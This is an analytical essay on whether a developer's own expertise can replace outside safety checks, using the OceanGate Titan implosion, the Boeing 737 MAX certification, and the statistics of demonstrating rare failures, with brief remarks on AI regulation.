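# Developer Competence as a Substitute for External Verification: Aviation, Autonomous Vehicles and Frontier AI

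## What the competence argument says and which checks it would replace

Companies that build aircraft, self-driving cars, medical software and large AI models usually understand them better than anyone outside the company. Governments have still tended to want someone else to check dangerous products before or soon after they go on sale. The dispute over how much these outside checks add is old in aviation and fairly new in artificial intelligence. Here, *competence* means the skill, staff and procedures needed to build a safe system and find its faults. *External verification* means a check by people the developer does not employ and cannot overrule, with enough access to evidence to contradict the developer. The competence argument is that a highly competent developer needs little external verification, and that imposing it may do harm.

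Few people defend the argument in this bare form. Executives and trade groups more often use it to ask for fewer outside checks, later ones, or permission for the company's own staff to do the checking.

### The premises

Proponents first argue that a manufacturer's engineers know which design choices were close calls and which tests failed before they passed, whereas an inspector who arrives late has to learn this from documents the same engineers wrote. They add that companies can outbid governments for the best people.

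The aviation industry made this argument to Congress in July 2014. Blakey (2014), testifying for the Aerospace Industries Association, urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to "allow maximum use of delegation", meaning that manufacturers' employees should do more of the certification work on the agency's behalf. On self-driving cars, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, a set of slides from November 2019, that developers have the "expertise, information, and access" to argue for a vehicle's safety over its whole life. He draws a rather different conclusion from this premise.

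The bluntest version of the argument comes from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who told NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that AI companies should set their own boundaries. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he said, as quoted by Futurism. Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023) reported that he thought nobody outside the industry knew enough to say where the limits should lie. Other executives disagreed, and Semafor contrasted his position with the tone that Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman were taking that month. In April, according to Fortune (2023), one of Schmidt's own biggest concerns had been that AI systems were becoming more complicated than people can fully comprehend. If that is right, the developers do not fully comprehend them either, and their advantage over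 a regulator is smaller than his May remarks imply.

Regulators' shortage of staff is the easiest premise to document. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended delegation by saying that without it the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). A government could fund that, at $180,000 per employee, if it chose to, but finding 10,000 suitable people is harder. Other agencies are worse off. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), on the loss of the submersible *Titan*, describes inspectors with no specialised training in submersibles, working from guidance that the service had not updated since 1993. A shortage of expertise is as much a reason to hire as to delegate. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety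 at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, agreed in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that federal car regulators struggle with software, and told Congress that they needed more software skill of their own.

Outside checks also take time. An assessor must learn a new design before judging it, and if the new product is safer than the one it replaces, more people die during the wait. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, puts deaths on American roads at roughly 32,000 a year, and a developer who honestly expects to cut that number will see each month of review as lives lost. Outside checks can also put secrets at risk. An assessor may need source code, design data or, for AI, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and every extra holder gives a rival or a spy another place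 to steal them from. The size of these problems depends a good deal on how the assessor works; for example, a reviewer who reads the code on the developer's premises takes no copy away.

Finally, proponents point out that a company whose product kills people already faces lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, so it has a strong incentive to find the faults first. Koopman thought this incentive weaker than it looks, because forced private arbitration lowers the expected cost of each injury or death, and a company chasing its next round of funding may cut corners and "bet on getting lucky". Schmidt also seems to have had doubts about reputation as a restraint, since he wanted the main AI companies to agree not to have "a race to the bottom".

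### Four kinds of check

The checks that the competence argument would remove depend on the system already in place. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses for new cars, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the legal standards, and the regulator may investigate afterwards. Under *type approval*, which Germany uses for new cars, an authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it.

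*Delegation* means that a regulator authorises a company's own employees to make findings of compliance on its behalf, much as a teacher marks pupils' coursework for an exam board, which then re-marks a sample. In American aviation, the scheme for delegating to a whole company is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Delegation is appealing because there is so much to check. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) describes the approval of an aircraft design as a review of thousands of separate compliance activities. The FAA appoints qualified people in industry to make many of the inspections.

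FAA officials object when critics call this self-certification. In testimony that the U.S. Department of Transportation published in 2019, the agency said that it "retains strict oversight authority" and decides how closely to involve itself based partly on how well the designee understands the rules and how novel the design is. In further testimony from the department, the FAA said that delegation dates to the 1920s and that the agency still sets the standards and makes the key decisions. The legal distinction is sound, but its practical value depends on how well the regulator chooses which findings to keep for itself. The regulator bases that choice partly on what the company says about its design, a weakness that matters in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

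*Third-party assessment* is an examination by an organisation other than the developer and its customer, often one that the developer chooses and pays. For example, the safety mark on a kettle often comes from a private laboratory that the maker hired.

These arrangements differ in how much external verification they involve. Self-certification involves none until the regulator opens an investigation. Type approval involves a lot, provided the authority's staff can understand the evidence and are free to refuse approval. Under delegation, only the checks that the regulator keeps or audits are external. Third-party assessment counts as external if the developer can neither withhold relevant evidence nor overrule the findings, and contracts vary on both points.

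A strong version of the competence argument would replace type approval with delegation, replace delegation with self-certification, and make third-party assessment optional. Blakey asked only for fuller use of delegation and stressed that the FAA would still audit the companies. Schmidt's proposal was looser than self-certification because the companies would also have written the standards.

### OceanGate's case against classing

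One company did explain at length why it was skipping third-party assessment: OceanGate, a Washington State firm that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In a February 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, it gave its reasons for not having its new submersible certified by a classification society. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect vessels against detailed published standards, and most big marine operators require classification for ships they charter.

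Some of OceanGate's reasoning was fair. Classing covers the vessel but not the people who operate it, and OceanGate held that operator error causes the vast majority of accidents at sea. Classification societies also had no ready standards for a carbon-fibre hull, so approval could take years. The company went further, writing that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation" and that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic relied on "experienced inside experts" instead. OceanGate also promised that *Titan*'s monitoring system, which checked the hull on every dive, would give warning in time to surface safely.

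On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard. U.S. Coast Guard investigators found that OceanGate had not made sure anyone analysed how many dives the hull could survive, had relied too heavily on the monitoring system and had failed to analyse its data properly. They concluded that the lack of third-party oversight and of experienced staff let the chief executive, Stockton Rush, ignore vital inspections and maintenance. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, from June 2026, adds that nobody had checked the finished carbon-fibre cylinder against the theoretical values in its design. Nor had anyone shown that the acoustic alarm would reliably sound early enough, and it did not work as intended on the last dive.

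Rush was piloting, so his reason to want a sound hull was at least as strong as any a lawsuit could have given him. That incentive did not save him, presumably because he thought the hull was sound. Reputation failed in a different way. In a March 2018 letter to Rush, the Marine Technology Society (2018) reported the "unanimous concern" of its industry members, who feared that an accident would have serious consequences for all of them. When competitors bear part of the reputational damage from a failure, the company that causes it has less reason to prevent it.

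OceanGate was small and its engineering was poor by the standards of its own trade, so we can't judge Boeing or Waymo by its failure. But outsiders to those companies face the same problem as a passenger who read OceanGate's blog post in 2019. The passenger could not tell whether the company had excellent in-house experts, because a company without them could have published the same post.

### Skill, candour and the product

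Accepting the competence argument means trusting that the developer is skilled, that it is candid (willing to report unfavourable findings fully and promptly), and that this particular product is safe. The premises about information and good engineers support the claim that the developer is skilled, but not the claim that it is candid.

The Coast Guard's findings show that OceanGate fell short on all of them. The hull was unsafe, and the company showed a lack of skill by not analysing how long it would last. OceanGate also lacked candour about the dive count, because it included 49 dives by an earlier, scrapped hull in *Titan*'s total. The new hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers towards a wreck at 3,840 metres.

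In other companies, competence, honesty and product safety do not always go together. A skilled and honest team can ship a dangerous product because the fault is somewhere nobody thought to look. Engineers may find a fault and their managers may keep it from the regulator. A mediocre company can sell a safe product for years, through luck or because the job is easy.

Skill, candour and product safety also require different evidence. Staff records, procedures and past projects help in judging skill. Judging candour requires comparing what the company reported with its own files. Judging product safety requires tests, design analysis and accident data. Liability complicates these judgements because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for faults and also a reason to keep quiet about the ones it finds. Koopman told Congress that self-driving companies had shown they would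 be "as opaque as possible about reliability and safety".

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A regulator can check a product for common failures by testing it, without assessing the company that made it. Checking for rare failures this way takes more testing than anyone can do before the product goes on sale.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile or per hour. Over *n* miles or hours, the expected number of failures is *rn*, and the chance of no failures is exp(−*rn*). A record with no failures is good evidence that the true rate is below *r* only if a product with rate *r* would seldom produce such a record. At the usual 95% confidence, exp(−*rn*) must be at most 0.05, so *rn* must be at least ln 20, or about 3.

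Koopman puts the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States at about one per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower rate therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with a slightly higher human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles, assuming the cars never kill anyone. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. For injuries, which are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million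 miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough, so road testing can answer some safety questions long before it can answer the one about deaths.

Demonstrating safety this way is much less feasible in aviation. If the target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the same calculation gives about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day about 820 years.

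In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through the software version of the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and they noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

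Butler and Finelli also tested whether developers could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement as they fix bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend held, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Bev Littlewood, a software-reliability researcher whom Butler and Finelli quote, called such techniques "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements".

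Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, another specialist in software reliability, also concluded in 1993 that for some systems, failure-free operation alone could never give enough confidence within a feasible amount of testing. They argued that an assessor has to draw on other evidence as well. Strigini later applied this to cars with Zhao, Robu and colleagues. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), they objected that earlier mileage calculations ignore everything known about a car before it reaches the road. They used a form of Bayesian inference, which updates a prior degree of belief as evidence arrives, and designed it to avoid optimistic bias when prior knowledge is thin. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method.

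A crude example, much simpler than their mathematics, illustrates what prior evidence can do. Suppose a new car is either flawless or exactly as deadly as an average human driver, and evidence about its design makes an assessor 90% sure that it is flawless. About 75 million miles without a death would then cut the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. An assessor who starts only 50% sure would need about 295 million miles to reach 5%. If the developer had oversold its design evidence, and the first assessor should also have started at 50%, then after 75 million miles without a death that assessor would put the doubt at 5% when it should be 32%.

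The competence argument's best support is that developers hold evidence regulators need. Direct evidence of very rare failures arrives too late, so regulators rely on developers, whose files contain the evidence that could replace it (design analysis, test records and the reasons behind each engineering decision). But developers also lack direct evidence of these failures. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a four in five chance of covering that distance without a death, and a fleet twice as deadly would have about a two in three chance. A company with a clean record over that distance cannot learn much from it about fatal crashes, and courts and customers do not yet have anything to punish. People still draw strong conclusions from such records. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange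 on a system-safety mailing list, a co-author of the Bayesian work complained of safety claims that rest on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

### Judging the company

If so much rests on the developer's own account, it makes sense to examine the developer, as Smith proposes. He argues that companies drive automated vehicles, in the sense that they act through their machines as well as their employees, and that regulators should therefore ask whether the company deserves trust. After a crash, a regulator can compare the vehicle with a human driver in the same manoeuvre, with comparable systems and with the last system that failed. These comparisons are not available before deployment, and Smith's standard at that stage is "reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of our trust".

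For Smith, a trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it thinks this is reasonably safe and why anyone should believe it. It sells only what it believes to be safe, supervises the product for as long as people use it, admits its limits and failures, and puts things right promptly and publicly. Regulators would expect a public *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They would question its assumptions and watch for early breaches of trust, including exaggerated claims, misrepresented evidence and forced confidential settlements. Smith asks why anyone who cannot trust a company when it calls its system "full self driving" should trust it when it calls the system safe.

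This approach is attractive because exaggerated marketing is visible years before 300 million miles of crash data are. However, an honest company can still make mistakes, and it can pass every one of Smith's tests while overlooking a fatal fault. That is presumably why he wants the safety case made public so that others can challenge it. Misrepresented evidence is also much harder to spot from outside than exaggerated marketing. Catching OceanGate's inflated dive count required the dive logs and the authority to ask for them. OceanGate's director of marine operations had inspected the first hull, lost his job and filed a whistleblower complaint in 2018. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency responsible, did not investigate the complaint in time. The U.S. Coast Guard board called this a missed opportunity for the government to step in before OceanGate tested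 that hull.

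## Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer certifies its own flight-control software

Boeing had the experience that OceanGate lacked. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, the company had been selling 737s for half a century, and about 1,500 people worked in the organisation that checked its designs on the agency's behalf. Within about two years, two of the new aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The MAX is a fairer test of the competence argument than *Titan* because Boeing's ability to build airliners was well established.

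### How delegation grew into ODA

For decades the FAA delegated certification work mostly to individuals. It appointed engineers employed by manufacturers, who reported their findings to the agency's own engineers. It also ran several schemes for delegating to whole companies, which a 2005 rule replaced with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Under ODA, the company picks the employees who act for the FAA, and company managers supervise them. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives.

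This put some distance between the representatives and the FAA. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a representative with a doubt first had to try to settle it inside Boeing, and one who spoke to an FAA engineer had to send Boeing's ODA office a summary of the conversation. The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA convened after the second crash, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

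The panel nevertheless defended delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them expertise they would otherwise lack, and the JATR held that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed out that US airlines had had one passenger fatality in more than ten years. That record shows that a country can delegate heavily and still have extremely safe air travel. It is weaker evidence for ODA in particular, since most airliners in American service during those years were designed before Boeing's 2009 authorisation, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

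The FAA's engagement with the MAX is open to question. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical people to each Boeing airliner programme. Some of them were new to the work. The FAA began by letting Boeing's ODA organisation accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, the documents that set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. By 2016 it had delegated 87%, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The 87% figure comes from a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later handed them over too.

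### What MCAS was for

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Tilting it raises or lowers the nose, and pilots adjust it so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The angle of attack is the angle at which the main wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The rules require an aircraft to be designed so that pilots must pull the control column steadily harder as the nose rises. The MAX risked failing that requirement in steep, tightening turns at high speed, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which made the column feel heavier by tilting the stabiliser slightly to bring the nose down. Airline pilots hardly ever fly such turns, so MCAS would hardly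 ever have acted.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a system of the same name. The JATR disagreed, because the MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways and used the stabiliser to alter the feel of the controls, a purpose for which the regulations were not written.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. Air moving slowly over the tail exerts less force, so the stabiliser had to move further. Boeing raised the limit on its movement in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Hart's covering letter describes the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

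Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign in March 2016. Teal later told congressional investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in a simulator. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. The competence argument assumes that a company knows its own product, but Teal, by his account, approved the design without knowing these facts, each of which was known to someone at Boeing.

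### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Engineers grade each possible failure by its worst effect, and the grade sets how often regulators will tolerate it. A *minor* failure may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours, a *major* one once in 100,000, a *hazardous* one once in 10 million and a *catastrophic* one once in 1 billion. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single fault, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophic failure.

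Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor, and an unwanted activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. To meet the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, Boeing assumed that an aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the extreme part of its flight range. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would then pass, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The JATR said this was not standard industry practice, and that the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand figure to help choose flight tests.

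These ratings depended on assumptions about how the pilot would respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. The full 2.5 degrees would take just over nine seconds.

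Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption before it enlarged the system. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies at least six internal Boeing documents from between 2015 and 2018 that recorded this result. At least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share the documents.

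One slow response from one pilot doesn't establish how long pilots generally take, but it should have prompted a proper study, particularly as test pilots are more skilled than most and usually know that a fault is coming. The JATR could find no research supporting the FAA's figure either, and part of that figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. NASA had tested working airline pilots on abnormal events and found that they took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

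### One sensor out of two

The MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It did, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor at a time.

Boeing's main analysis of combined failures had missed the problem for an understandable reason. Before MCAS existed, the engineers had already rated the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, as catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when they added MCAS. But a worst case can be tolerable if it is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. Two independent failures would then happen in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which is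 within the limit of once in a billion. If MCAS makes a failure of the one sensor it is using potentially catastrophic, the relevant rate is once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit.

The rules for updating old designs made this easier to overlook. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer modifying an approved aircraft has to assess what it changes and whatever the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and although MCAS used their readings, it did not affect them. The rule did not clearly cover unchanged parts that affect a new system.

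Boeing also did not update the safety assessment after the 2016 redesign. It reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds made no significant difference. It also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. The JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any MCAS software version after the one limited to high speeds.

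### What the FAA heard, and when

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Engineers develop MCAS for high-speed turns | Boeing mentions it in meetings without emphasis |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim | No sign that the representative who agreed told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the low-speed redesign; Boeing asks to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agrees, but the officials who do so don't know about the redesign |
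| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative does not pass them on |
| From October 2018 | Boeing explains MCAS after the first crash | The FAA gains a full understanding of Boeing's safety assessments |

FAA staff involved in the flight tests heard about the enlarged system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News's report on the inspector general's June 2020 timeline. In the early meetings, Boeing had concentrated on the engines and other major differences from the earlier 737 (Insurance Journal, 2020).

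The paperwork would not have helped the certification engineers much. Boeing had revised documents from the previous 737 instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. None made clear to the FAA which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The agency received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and only when the aircraft was ready for official flight tests, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal files. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents showing the increase in MCAS's power.

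A separate FAA board decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft. Because the manual omitted MCAS, the board also had too little information about the system to judge. Pilots then flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to one of the airline's MAXs. On the next flight its readings were wrong and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention cutting the power in his maintenance entry.

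The next crew did not know about it. On 29 October MCAS activated more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off, with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. By then the FAA had told airlines to have crews cut electric power to the stabiliser if this happened, and the Ethiopian pilots did so. They then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which is harder to move at higher speeds. They could not move it far enough, and restored the power shortly before the crash.

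The MAX carried paying passengers for 17 months before its first fatal accident, so anyone judging it by its record during that time would have called it safe.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its use of a single sensor, a badly calibrated sensor from a repair shop in Florida, and an incomplete maintenance entry. The investigators also rejected photographs said to show the test after the sensor's installation, because they were of a different aircraft. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about how the crew handled the aircraft.

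The House Committee put more weight on Boeing's management. Its Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating, received about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed two dozen people. They concluded that Boeing had a "culture of concealment" and that the FAA had failed to oversee the company. The JATR instead described fragmented documents and poor communication, but it had much less time, including only two weeks with Boeing's certification documents, and the FAA had asked it to examine the process, not to assign blame.

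These accounts are largely compatible. Both inquiries found that the FAA did not understand MCAS, that Boeing relied too heavily on pilots to correct MCAS's faults, and that nobody redid the safety analysis in 2016. They differ mainly over motive, on which the House Committee had internal emails and formal, though unsworn, interviews that the JATR lacked. The committee's report was partisan, but Republicans did not dispute its basic chronology. AJOT reported in 2020 that the committee's two leading Republicans on aviation read the inspector general's timeline as showing that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions needed rethinking.

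Poor maintenance and pilot error do not excuse the flaws in Boeing's safety case. Sensors fail and mechanics make mistakes, and manufacturers grade failures by severity to make sure that an aircraft survives them.

### Correct code, wrong requirements

None of these investigations traced the MCAS activations to a programming error. Knowing what the software checks are helps explain how software can pass them and still bring down an aircraft.

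The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers assign software to a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Higher levels also require more thorough testing. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B they must also take every branch both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

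The developer must meet some of the objectives "with independence", about 30 at Level A but only a handful at Level C. This means that someone other than the author of the requirement, code or test has to check it. That person can work for the same company and even on the same team. The rule is sensible because people are bad at spotting their own mistakes, but a colleague who shares the author's employer, deadline and assumptions does not provide external verification.

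The standard's larger limitation is that it starts from requirements that other engineers have already written. A simplified requirement for MCAS might be to move the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the active sensor reports an angle of attack above a certain threshold. A tester would feed in a high reading and confirm that the software issues the stabiliser command at the right rate, and a second engineer would check the test and agree that it passed. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor reported a high angle and the software issued that command. Testing the same code to Level A would have produced stronger evidence that it would issue the command under those conditions.

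To find the mistake, someone had to ask whether the aircraft should rely on one sensor at all. That question belongs to an earlier stage, for which Boeing had chosen to follow a separate industry guide, ARP4754A. The guide requires developers to check requirements and the assumptions behind them against the whole aircraft, but the JATR found that Boeing had applied it only to the parts it had changed. Boeing also kept its assumptions, such as that the pilot would respond quickly, in separate documents from the requirements that depended on them, and it had no obvious way to notice when a change made an assumption false.

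Another fault in the MAX, closer to an ordinary software mistake, affected an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The supplier's software showed the alert only on aircraft whose buyers had also paid for an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault, then found it in August 2017. An authorised representative agreed to wait until 2020 for the fix. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the first crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. Boeing showed a lack of skill in missing the fault and a lack of candour in keeping quiet once it had found it.

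### Skill, secrecy, money or a weak regulator

The mistakes in the MCAS analysis were serious, and some broke Boeing's own rules. Boeing's design requirements prohibited the system from interfering with recovery from a dive. Under its instructions for safe design, engineers were to remove a hazard or design around it before relying on pilots to deal with it. Yet some people at Boeing could see the danger. Besides the representatives who raised concerns about the sensor, an engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of balance.

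Boeing lacked a procedure for turning such worries into a new analysis. Each design team assessed the safety of its own system, and the JATR could not establish whether any independent group coordinated the assessments. Competence includes procedures as well as people, so Boeing's competence fell short even though its engineers were good.

There is also strong evidence of concealment. The minutes of the June 2013 meeting record a warning that "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function" the company might face more certification and training work. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The government prosecuted only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing sought to remove MCAS from the manual within hours of approving the redesign, but the House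 Committee could not tell whether the two decisions were connected.

Concealment explains why outsiders did not catch the fault, but it is a poor explanation of why the fault existed. Nothing in these findings suggests that Boeing's managers thought MCAS was likely to crash an aircraft and sold it anyway. They seem to have played down a system they believed was safe, and so lost the chance for someone else to tell them it was unsafe.

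Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the earlier 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have put that objective at risk. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

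Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA felt this pressure too. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular finding about MCAS, but it does show that many of the employees the FAA relied on to speak up were worried about doing so.

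Commercial pressure explains the direction of Boeing's errors better than it explains the crashes themselves, since every aircraft programme has deadlines and budgets and most new airliners don't crash. Describing MCAS as part of an old system, leaving it out of the manual and assuming that pilots would respond quickly all reduced the testing or training that Boeing had to pay for. Honest mistakes would have been more likely to include some that raised those costs.

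The FAA had trouble questioning what Boeing submitted. It asked whether all the small differences between the MAX and the earlier 737 might together require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them together and that the FAA's guidance did not require it, and the agency accepted this answer in January 2016. It also accepted Boeing's case that a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive to install. The crews in both crashes later faced a confusing mass of alerts.

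Lack of staff is only part of the reason, since more engineers would not have helped much if their managers were going to overrule them. The House Committee documented FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 49% expected safety concerns to go unaddressed.

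The failure to redo the safety assessment in 2016 seems the most important of these explanations. It was a failure of competence, and it would have been dangerous even if Boeing had been completely candid. Boeing's lack of candour and the FAA's weakness then removed the best chances of correcting it.

### The replies, and what an outside check could have caught

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested to Congress that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed that they had followed the established process, and the House Committee accepted that not every failure by a Boeing representative to inform the FAA broke a rule. This is some defence of the two organisations' conduct, but it is rather damning of the system, because a manufacturer could follow the process and still leave its regulator ignorant of the most dangerous software on the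 aircraft.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In its own review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing responded to the audit by saying it had made significant changes, including a company-wide *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding, assessing and controlling risks over a product's life. Fierce Electronics noted that Boeing's statement did not mention ODA. That same week the FAA collected $5.4 million from Boeing for failing to meet the terms of a 2015 settlement, and Boeing agreed to pay another $1.2 million over cases that included undue pressure on its representatives. The two penalties, neither of them for MCAS, totaled $6.6 million, about a thirtieth of the minimum that the Southwest clause could have cost Boeing. Congress had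 by then allowed larger fines for such undue pressure.

The JATR believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had kept the work. That is plausible, since an engineer who saw all of MCAS described in one place would have had good reason to ask about the sensor. But the JATR made this judgement after two crashes had exposed the fault, so it may reflect hindsight.

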